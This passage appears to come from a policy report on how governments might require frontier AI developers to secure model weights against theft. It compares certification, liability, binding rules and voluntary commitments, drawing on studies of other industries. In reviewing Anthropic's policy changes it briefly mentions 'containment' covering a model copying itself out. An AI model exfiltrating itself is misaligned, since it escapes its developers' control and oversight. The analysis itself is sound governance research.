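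The protection gives developers a reason to join and to stay. Suppose a certifier demands defenses against most state operations, which in the earlier example would cost the developer $100 million a year more than they save it. The developer will join if protection from lawsuits is worth more than that. Once certified, it could let the defenses lapse and hope that nobody notices. If the certifier has a 50 percent chance of noticing within the year, the protection has to be worth at least $200 million to keep the developer honest:

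chance of losing the certificate × value of the protection ≥ saving from letting the defenses lapse

But if protection from lawsuits also covered harm done by thieves, the developer would lose less from a theft, and security would depend even more on the certifier. Developers may also choose the least demanding certifier. Ball relies on the government to revoke the licenses of lax certifiers, so officials would still need enough expertise to recognize bad security work, although they would have fewer organizations to watch. The proposal also needs legislation, because only a law can take away other people's right to sue.

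*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, goes further. It proposes that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators. Every company the government targets would have to buy the services of one, though it could choose which, so the scheme is still a mandate. Competition should reward regulators that achieve the required results at the lowest cost. With model weights, however, a lax regulator may appear to achieve the same result as a strict one until someone discovers a theft.

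## The view that security duties should be binding from the start

A theft may show that a regulator was too lax, but stricter rules would come too late to protect the stolen model. Supporters of binding duties therefore want the law to require strong defenses from the start, without waiting to see whether developers will build them voluntarily. They accept that persuasion may work with most developers, but worry about how long a regulator would spend persuading the rest.

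### Why escalation may not suit weight theft

Gunningham (2023) summarizes responsive regulation as an approach in which regulators escalate only where dialogue fails. Gunningham and Sinclair (2017), in *Smart regulation*, also prefer to start with less interventionist measures. Starting with persuasion makes more sense for a factory that pollutes a river than for a developer protecting model weights. If two years of persuasion fail, the regulator can still order the factory to stop, and the delay has meant two more years of pollution. A developer whose weights are stolen in that time cannot get them back by improving its defenses.

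The invented figures from the last section show what a delay might cost. A developer that can stop criminals and insiders has a 4 percent chance of theft each year, and one with the strongest defenses has a 0.5 percent chance. Suppose the strongest defenses take two years to build. If the law requires them at once, the chance of a theft within four years is 1 − 0.96² × 0.995², or 8.8 percent. If a regulator first spends two years on persuasion that fails, the chance is 1 − 0.96⁴, or 15.1 percent. If a theft costs society $20 billion, the extra 6.3 percentage points add about $1.3 billion in expected losses, while the delay saves $680 million in security spending. If a theft costs $10 billion, the delay saves slightly more than it costs. The case for binding duties therefore depends heavily on how much harm a stolen model could do.

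Escalation also depends on whether a developer cooperates, but cooperation matters less when the attacker is a state. A developer could answer every question and fix every fault that inspectors find, yet still have defenses that stop only criminal gangs. The regulator would have no reason to escalate, and a foreign intelligence service could still steal the weights. A legal duty could instead name the attackers that the defenses must stop. If nobody yet knows how to reach SL5, however, the law can only require a dated plan for getting there.

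The effects of a theft may fade even though the theft cannot be undone, because a stolen model loses much of its value once better ones are available for free. The argument from irreversibility is therefore weaker when the thief is a rival company, which gains only a temporary lead, than when the thief needs the model only once, for example to help design a biological weapon.

### Rules before the harm or liability after it

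A government could also leave security to developers and make them pay for the harm if someone steals their weights. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run.

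Developers know their own systems better than any official does, which favors using liability to address weight theft, because liability lets developers choose their defenses. But intelligence agencies know more about foreign attackers, and that favors rules specifying which attackers the defenses must stop.

A developer whose model is stolen may escape a lawsuit over the harm that follows, which strongly favors rules. The victim of a cyberattack would have to show that the attacker used a stolen model, identify its developer and prove that poor security allowed the theft. The developer may not know about the theft, and an intelligence agency that knows may refuse to reveal how it found out.

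A developer may also be unable to pay. In the earlier example, a theft costs the developer $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion, and the developer will defend against most state operations only if its own loss is at least $7 billion. Liability raises its expected loss to:

$2 billion + chance of having to pay × the most it could pay, up to $18 billion

A developer that could pay the full $18 billion would build those defenses if it expected at least a 28 percent chance of having to pay. It would build the strongest defenses only if it put that chance at about 63 percent or more. A developer that could pay only $4 billion would build neither, even if it were certain to lose in court, because its total loss would still be only $6 billion.

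Running costs matter less, because there are so few frontier developers that inspecting them all would be cheap compared with the possible harm. A regulator does have to pay its inspectors every year, while courts cost little until someone sues.

These considerations favor rules for weight security, but liability can still help. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better for society than using either alone, because regulators may misjudge a risk and companies may escape paying for harm they cause. The possibility of being held liable in court would give a large developer some reason to exceed a weak security standard.

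### What RAND found in other industries

A 2025 study by Mitch and colleagues examined American industries that already have common security rules. It counts seven sets of rules, although its overview lists eight. The eight cover chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, contractors with classified information and contractors with other sensitive military information. Most come from government, but the payment card industry wrote its own.

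The researchers identified four elements that a regime needs. Where one was weak, companies were less likely to comply and security gaps were more common.

| Element | What it involves | An example of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | Legal authority, money and expert staff | The number of investigators for health-record security fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose |
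| Security requirements | Clear expectations about what companies must protect and how well | Officials had not updated cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade |
| Verification | Audits, reports, scans or tests | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so payment companies with serious weaknesses received certificates |
| Enforcement | Penalties, loss of benefits or bad publicity | Some electricity companies did not fully follow voluntary standards, and Congress provided for penalties in 2005 |

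The regimes mostly reserved punishment for serious, repeated or willful violations. RAND's proposal for government-enforced AI security standards does the same. A developer that failed an audit would first agree to a corrective plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix critical faults and 90 days for moderate ones. If it did not follow the plan, the regulator could fine it, with penalties for the worst failures starting at $10 million and rising by perhaps $5 million a day. The regulator could also halt training or release. This is an enforcement pyramid, so supporters of binding duties and supporters of responsive regulation disagree less about how a regulator should treat a developer than about whether the developer should have a legal duty before they first talk.

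Mitch and colleagues compared that proposal with three others:

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and the researchers had too little public data on companies' security to conclude firmly which approach protects best. They also rate the burden of industry certification as low in their summary but moderate in a more detailed comparison.

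The "high" rating for security is also less impressive than it sounds, because the government-enforced standards aim for SL3 and SL4, while the top tier of authorization for federal use, which covers models handling Secret and Top Secret data, calls for the equivalent of SL5. But a developer could avoid that tier by not seeking classified work, whereas the government-enforced standards would apply to every developer of a high-risk model.

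### How defense contractors lost the right to vouch for themselves

A binding duty achieves little if nobody checks whether companies meet it. American defense contractors must protect sensitive military information on their own networks, but the Defense Department at first let them attest to their own compliance. In 2019, its inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently use the required controls. According to Mitch and colleagues, the failings included missing multifactor login, poor management of software vulnerabilities and weak protection of sensitive information. RAND's scale places multifactor login in SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs.

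The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment before they can win a contract. It published the program's final rule in October 2024. A contracting rule followed in September 2025, with a timetable of four phases:

- From November 10, 2025, new contracts could require contractors to assess themselves against the standard and report the result.
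- From November 10, 2026, many contracts involving sensitive information were due to require certification by an outside assessor.
- From November 10, 2027, contracts for the most sensitive programs are due to require an assessment by the government.
- From November 10, 2028, the requirements are due to apply to all relevant contracts.

On this timetable, outside certification becomes a regular condition only in late 2026, seven years after the audit. A similar program for AI developers could move faster because there are few of them. But the defense program could build on an established security standard, and AI developers have no agreed standard yet.

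### Why some developers ask for binding rules

Some frontier developers now want binding federal rules too. OpenAI published a blueprint for them on June 2, 2026, and called for mandatory national rules again in September. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines the June blueprint clause by clause and notes that Anthropic released a stricter proposal eight days after it, one that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

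OpenAI's blueprint has only one sentence on the duty to protect weights, a recommendation that companies use cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure the weights of unreleased models. The sentence doesn't specify which attackers the protections must stop, so Congress could enact it without requiring more than developers already do.

Other clauses would help officials check compliance. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year and report unauthorized access to sensitive weights. Assessors certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, would periodically examine developers' security. But the reporting duty covers incidents "involving deployed models", so on a literal reading a developer might not have to report the theft of an unreleased model.

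OpenAI also wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers would remain liable for severe harm, but Khan objects that liability does not undo a catastrophe. She also doubts that enough qualified outside assessors exist, and suggests that the government could do the assessments itself while there are only about five frontier developers.

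An established developer has several reasons to want a mandate, one of which is that its competitors would also have to pay for security. The $150 million package from the earlier examples would cost 0.75 percent of annual turnover for a developer with $20 billion, but 75 percent for one with $200 million. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that startups reach as they approach the frontier. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, and CAISI to work with developers on some of its methods for measuring those risks.

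The public also benefits if OpenAI's competitors have to protect their weights, so these motives don't make the proposal wrong. But the motives are a good reason for legislators to decide for themselves where to set the threshold and how strong the defenses must be.

### Objections to binding duties

Critics say rules fall behind attackers, and the outdated guidance for chemical plants supports this criticism. Khan also points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report. Leaving the methods to developers, as in co-regulation, would keep the law current for longer, but an agency that wanted to raise the standard would still have to consult the public and give reasons. An industry body can change voluntary standards faster, although its members can ignore the changes.

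The cost to smaller companies is harder to avoid. Mitch and colleagues suggest tiers based on the number of computing operations used in training, with the full duties applying above 10²⁶. Developers below 10²³ would only have to register their models, meet basic standards and certify their own compliance. This protects most startups, but a growing company would face much higher costs when it crossed a threshold. A developer that found a way to train with less computation could also have a dangerous model in a lower tier. Many small companies in defense contracting found the security rules a barrier, and the government offered free advice and training where it could not reduce the requirements. It could help small AI developers in the same way, though a secure building costs far more than such training.

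Critics also expect developers to do the minimum. Experts told Mitch and colleagues that detailed rules can turn security into box-ticking, although one security manager found such rules easier to understand and follow. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage proposes combining federal fines for breaking specific security standards with incentives for honest reporting of mistakes and private rewards, such as lower insurance premiums, for developers that exceed the standards.

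Minimum compliance is less of a problem when the law sets a high minimum. In the earlier example, a law that required defenses against only criminals and insiders would require only what the developer would do anyway, and might encourage a more cautious developer to cut back. If the law required defenses against most state operations, the yearly chance of theft would fall from 4 to 2 percent, even if the developer did no more than comply.

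## Whether cooperation in other industries lasted without a threat

AI developers and governments have worked together on weight security for only a few years, too short a time to show whether their cooperation will last. Chemical companies, pipeline operators and nuclear plants have longer records, and some of them cooperated for years with no penalty for stopping.

This evidence is limited because researchers cannot assign threats to industries at random, so they mostly compare companies that also differed in other ways. Some of those companies feared a law for their whole industry, while others faced fines or inspections of their own, and these pressures did not all have the same effect.

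### Chemical companies with no penalty for falling behind

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favorable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association responded with a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the grade. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had not expelled any for failing to meet the requirements.

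In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used a public register of toxic releases to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry that year.

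Members polluted more than comparable companies when the program began. Over the decade the whole industry cut its weighted releases by nearly half, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members continued at the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have directed outside pressure toward companies that had not joined.

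They were cautious about claiming that the program did harm. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, few companies joined or left after 1990, so that test had little data to draw on. Members may also have reported their releases more honestly, which would have made them look more polluting at the start. It is safer to conclude that the program did not visibly reduce pollution.

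The program may have done better on accidents than on pollution. In two later papers, both from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied the years 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that join and those that don't. In one, they found that members' plants released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants outside the program. In the other, they found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than half. This difference is what one would expect if companies keep the promises that serve their own interests, because an explosion destroys a company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

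Responsible Care had no penalties of its own, but its members did face outside pressure. Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes emerged in industries that citizens and government thought lacked self-control or were inherently unsafe. The chemical companies had good reason to fear new laws, but this was not enough to make members improve faster. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the whole industry instead of on the company responsible. A member could therefore benefit from the program's reputation without doing what the program asked.

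King and Lenox add that the companies had joined forces to protect their reputation. A fishing community that overfishes loses its own fish, but a trade association can protect its members by changing what the public thinks of them, even if they pollute as much as before. An accord on AI security could likewise improve its signatories' reputation without improving their security if they mainly wanted to reassure the public.

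In 2002 the association's spokesman answered the criticism by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had a mandatory security program with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King and Lenox's results therefore describe the earlier version, which had no outside checks. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King's later summary of research on such programs, concludes that the effective ones discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

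### Factories that promised to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied promises that individual companies made to a regulator. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to examine which facilities that committed to police themselves went on to comply better.

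Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's sense of obligation but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

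These results suggest that a threat does not always help. Frequently inspected companies behaved better, but companies were less likely to keep a promise they had made under an explicit threat. One explanation is that companies that volunteer already want to improve, while companies that promise under threat want the threat to go away. In that case, the threat persuaded less committed companies to sign but did not weaken any company's commitment. Short and Toffel could not fully determine whether the threat had weakened commitment or only drawn in less committed companies, because the companies decided for themselves whether to make the promise.

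Every facility in the study also had a legal duty to comply with the Clean Air Act, so even those that promised "without a threat" could be fined for breaking it. The study therefore supports a friendly approach to companies that already have binding duties, as in the European arrangement for AI developers, more than it supports leaving companies without such duties.

### What happened after the pressure eased

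Heritier and Eckert found that the European paper industry kept its recycling promises better than the plastics industry after the threat of legislation faded. But two cases cannot show how often commercial incentives make up for a weaker threat, and both agreements began under a threat, so there was no industry that had signed without one to compare them with. The cases also do not establish that a stronger threat would have improved the plastics industry's performance, since plastic may have been harder to recycle.

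American pipelines show what can happen when a government could impose rules but prefers not to. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security, had legal power to issue binding rules. For more than a decade, it instead relied on voluntary guidelines and offered to review companies' defenses. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that TSA's pipeline security staff had numbered as few as one person in 2014 and never more than 14 between 2010 and 2018. The guidelines asked companies to identify their critical facilities, but at least 34 of the 100 pipeline systems that TSA considered most critical had identified none.

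On May 7, 2021, criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the fuel used on the East Coast. They got in through an old remote-access account that did not require multifactor login. The company shut the pipeline down for several days, and drivers in the Southeast queued for gasoline. Before the attack, TSA had offered Colonial a voluntary review of its cyber defenses, but the company postponed it. Its chief executive told Congress that the pandemic and an office move had caused the delay.

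TSA issued its first binding directive before the end of the month. It required pipeline companies to report cyberattacks to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and compare their defenses with the guidelines. A second directive in July required specific protective measures. Companies complained that some of these did not suit the equipment that runs a pipeline, and in 2022 TSA rewrote the directive to specify the results companies had to achieve and let them propose their own methods.

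The audit is better evidence than the attack that voluntary guidelines were not working, because it found before the attack that many companies had not taken a basic step in the guidelines. The attack does not prove that relying on voluntary guidelines caused the failure, since companies with binding duties also suffer ransomware attacks. Public evidence cannot show how many attacks the directives have prevented. TSA could have threatened companies with rules at any time during those years, but a power that officials never mention and have no staff to use does not seem to influence companies much.

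The change also came quickly because everyone could see the failure. Gas stations closed, and TSA acted within three weeks. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the failure would be harder to see because the developer's products would keep running as usual.

### How a threat broke up a private agreement

A believable threat can also damage cooperation that is going well. Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, uses documents and 18 interviews to describe a case of this in European freight transport. In the early 1990s, European operators used many incompatible containers, because the standard international container wastes space when loaded with European pallets. Companies that combined road and rail transport began to design a common container through a committee of CEN, a European standards body. By May 1997 they had reached a preliminary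 agreement on two sizes. The larger would hold up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 in the equivalent international container.

In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognize the new container design as an official European standard. Using it would still be voluntary, but the Commission hinted at further legislation and would not say what it planned. Rumors spread that the Commission might limit subsidies to only those companies that used the new container, or remove other containers from the market after some years.

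Companies that had ignored the committee now joined it to change the design or stop it. Canal operators complained that many barges could carry only three of the wider new containers side by side instead of four, reducing their capacity by a quarter. Their association lacked the resources for much committee work, but it could lobby. Opponents persuaded national governments to drop the proposal, and the Commission withdrew it in 2008. By then the Commission had also loosened its rules on vehicle sizes, which allowed a larger container that the new design could not compete with.

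Meyer concludes that not all companies want to avoid legislation, because some would gain from a law that imposed their preferred design on competitors. Meyer also concludes that a small group can often agree only because those who would object have stayed away. A threat of legislation gives the objectors more at stake, so they get involved, as do legislators they can appeal to.

The case is weaker evidence against threats than it first appears. Six years had passed since the preliminary agreement, and most of the industry had not adopted the design, so the effort might have stalled even without the threat. Meyer calls the Commission's threat credible because the companies believed it, but the national governments could block it. The Commission also seemed ready to impose one group's solution, whereas Héritier and Eckert studied industries that wanted to prevent legislation. In the later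 journal version, Meyer (2013) claims only that the usual belief about threats "needs to be refined".

Containers are useful only if many companies use the same kind, but each developer can isolate its weights in its own way. A threat to require adequate protection against named attackers would therefore cause less of this trouble than a threat to require a particular design. If Congress seemed likely to make every developer keep its weights in buildings it owned, cloud providers and the companies that rent computers from them would fight the rule.

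### Fines that replace an obligation

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents sometimes arrived late, so a teacher had to stay with their children. After four weeks, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Late pickups at the six centers rose to about twice their earlier level and stayed there after the centers dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

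Before the fine, parents may have felt that lateness imposed on the teacher. Afterward they could think of the extra time as a service they had paid for. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered a less psychological explanation, that parents had not known what a center would do if they were often late and learned from the small fine that they had little to fear.

Parents collecting children are very different from companies guarding computer files, and a $3 fine reveals little about the effect of a large one. But the experiment is a warning about small penalties. In the earlier examples, a developer could save $90 million a year by dropping its security measures. A fine of $1 million, the most that California can seek for one violation of its law, would offset little of that saving and might teach the developer that breaking its promises was cheap. A fine of several hundred million dollars would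 exceed a full year's saving.

Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied a closer equivalent in *Trust and Compliance* (1994), part of their wider research on 410 Australian nursing homes. They asked managers how inspectors had treated them, then followed the results of later inspections. Homes whose managers felt that inspectors had trusted them improved more over the following two years.

Inspectors may have trusted the managers who were already keen to improve, which would produce the same pattern. The government also provided much of the homes' income and could withhold money from bad ones, so this was trust between managers and officials who had real power. Another paper by Makkai and Braithwaite from the same research found that leniency did not work well either, and that homes improved most when inspectors made their disapproval clear but treated managers with respect.

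Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker tested responsive regulation more directly in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009). They drew on a survey of 999 large Australian businesses and focused on those that the country's competition and consumer regulator had investigated. They distinguished between matching the regulator's severity to a company's cooperation and treating the company in a respectful, restorative way. Matching severity to cooperation had a limited effect on companies' behaviour but none on their attitudes. Respectful treatment improved their attitudes to the regulator but did not clearly change their behaviour.

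These results come from companies' own accounts of the investigations, and a company that was treated leniently may remember the investigators as fair. The results are still a useful check on the nursing-home study. A developer's security staff might like a considerate inspector but fail to persuade their employer to pay for an isolated network.

### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

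Supporters of voluntary cooperation often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. It rates the plants, and chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting. The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO had greatly improved safety. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

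INPO's methods do not depend on fines. A chief executive whose plant has a bad rating has to face every other chief executive in the business, and engineers learn better methods when they inspect other companies' plants. INPO also keeps its reports confidential, which encourages plant staff to be candid. A body for frontier developers could copy all of these methods.

But the operators faced other pressures at the same time. Their mutual insurer required them to belong to INPO and considered its ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and could close a plant. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

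The case of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that INPO needed the NRC. INPO criticized the plant's management for years without much success. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to close. INPO then wrote a scathing report to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure probably made them leave sooner, but the company had resisted that pressure until the NRC acted.

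All of these pressures acted on every operator at once, so comparing operators cannot separate their effects. No American plants, for example, had INPO but not the NRC. INPO's supporters can reasonably say that the NRC alone had failed to prevent Three Mile Island. INPO is therefore good evidence that an industry body can add to what a regulator achieves, but it gives little reason to think that such a body would work without a regulator.

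King and Lenox note two other advantages INPO had over Responsible Care: it involved fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. Most electricity companies at the time had local monopolies and could recover safety costs from customers. There are even fewer frontier developers, but they compete fiercely, and no utility commission sets their prices to cover the cost of security.

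### How far this carries over to frontier developers

The evidence is strongest for the claim that outside pressure gets cooperation started. INPO followed a nuclear accident and Responsible Care followed a loss of public trust after Bhopal, but only the two European recycling agreements clearly followed a specific threat of legislation. Cooperation can also start without a threat, as it did when the freight companies began work on a common container because it suited their business.

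Whether companies need a threat to keep cooperating depends on whether cooperating means staying in a program or doing the work it requires. Responsible Care gained members during the years when its members were improving more slowly than other companies. The plastics industry also stayed in its agreement. Companies seldom gain anything by publicly leaving a voluntary program when they can stay in it and do less. So if security partnerships decay, developers will probably keep attending the meetings after they stop doing the expensive work.

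The claim that a threat makes cooperation effective has the weakest support, at least if the threat is a law covering the whole industry. The cases differ more in whether someone checked each company and could act against it than in whether there was a threat of such a law.

| Industry | Who checked individual companies | What could happen to one that fell behind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, to 1996 | Companies graded themselves | Expulsion, which never happened | No visible benefit for pollution |
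| Facilities under the Clean Air Act | Government inspectors | Fines under existing law | Promises kept more often under close inspection |
| Pipelines, before 2021 | A very small TSA staff | Nothing under the guidelines | Many critical systems had not taken a basic step |
| Nuclear plants | INPO and the NRC | Peer pressure, higher premiums or closure | Better safety, from a mixture of causes |

Four or even six cases are too few to establish a rule, and the industries differ in many other ways. But the pattern fits Short and Toffel's finding about inspection, which comes from a much larger sample. It also fits King and Lenox's suggestion that an industry's self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the companies who can find out what each one is doing. They noted that they could do their study only because American law made chemical companies disclose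 their releases. Officials have no comparable record for weight security.

Oversight is easier because there are few frontier developers. An agency could inspect each of them often, as INPO does with nuclear plants, and their chief executives already know one another. The developers can afford strong defenses, so a regulator seldom has to choose between security and a company's survival. But they can also afford fines that would deter a nursing home.

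State attackers make the comparison much less certain. The hazards at chemical and nuclear plants do not adapt to safety measures, so a chemical company that kept its promises in 1990 could expect roughly the same effort to work in 1991. But a foreign intelligence service changes its methods when a developer's defenses improve, and it can choose the developer with the weakest defenses. Colonial was the only one of these cases with a deliberate attacker, and that attacker was a criminal gang using an old account. None of the studies tested whether any mixture of trust and threats can make companies keep improving their defenses against an opponent with a government's resources.

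## What developers have done with their voluntary security commitments

Frontier developers first promised the American government in July 2023 that they would protect model weights, and they have rewritten their security policies several times since. Most of the record of these commitments consists of documents the companies chose to publish, so it is better evidence of what they promised than of how secure they are.

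### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The third commitment was to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights through cybersecurity, safeguards against insiders and limits on staff access. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

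The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any on the market at the time. On a literal reading, OpenAI could have left the weights of GPT-4 poorly guarded without breaking its promise.

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They again promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights. They also promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This last promise went further than the White House commitments by specifying what a company should do if its safeguards were not good enough. But each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could penalize a company for ignoring them.

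### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 signatories had kept their promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. They looked for answers in documents each company had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

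The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. Its three questions covered cybersecurity for weights, insider threats and access limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and no company earned all three. Only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider-threat program.

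The study's abstract puts the average score for weight security at 17 percent, but its results section puts it at 22.9 percent. The higher figure can't be right, because only five companies scored any points and none scored more than two, so together they had at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21 percent. An average of 17 percent means they scored eight points in total.

A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence, not that the company guarded its weights badly. The companies had not promised to publish any evidence on this subject, and full details of their defenses would help a thief. Some of the companies with a zero hardly develop models at all, and Meta gave away the weights of its leading model. But the companies that matter most still did poorly. The six Forum members earned all eight points awarded, 44 percent of the 18 available to them, compared with an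 average of 74 percent across all the commitments. At least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company may have described a program it would have had anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, perhaps six months after making it, and whether they changed their behavior. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

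### What Anthropic kept and what it weakened

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest record of how a developer's promises changed, because the company publishes each version with a list of changes. The first version appeared in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safety and security measures. Anthropic grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It designed ASL-3 for models that could, for example, help someone with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons.

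In October 2024 Anthropic described the security measures it planned for ASL-3. Access to the model weights would be temporary and require approval from more than one person. The company would also plant fake weights to catch intruders and search its offices for listening devices. Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025 with a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need it. The company has since promised to maintain or improve these protections, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the think tank GovAI, notes that the 2026 rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not lower any existing ones.

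Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before it had to meet it. Until May 14, 2025, the only insiders excluded from the threats the standard had to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. From that date, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from someone bypassing its safeguards than from theft. It also said that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. The argument about which danger is more likely is reasonable, but one employee would be enough to steal the weights.

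Anthropic had also narrowed its promises in October 2024, when it dropped a commitment to protect less dangerous models against distillation. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that version, adds that the company had moved from "containment" to security alone. Containment was meant to cover both theft of a model and a model copying itself out.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made the largest change. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do. The second category includes security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. Anthropic recommends this level for models that could help create new biological weapons or automate AI research, but no longer promises to reach it regardless of what others do. Anthropic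 also dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

Anthropic said that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, since it promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges that argument itself.

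The new promises depend on Anthropic's competitors:

- If Anthropic clearly leads in developing a model that could greatly speed up AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.
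- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a delay when a close competitor has weak security, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears. The second promise is also hard to trigger, because it requires strong evidence about every competitor. Suppose four competitors all have excellent security, and Anthropic has an independent 60 percent chance of establishing this for each one. It would then have a 13 percent chance (0.6⁴) of establishing it for all four.

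Anthropic later made clear that it could still pause in other cases, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that it "would strongly consider" doing so. This gives competitors and governments some indication of Anthropic's intentions but does not oblige the company to do anything.

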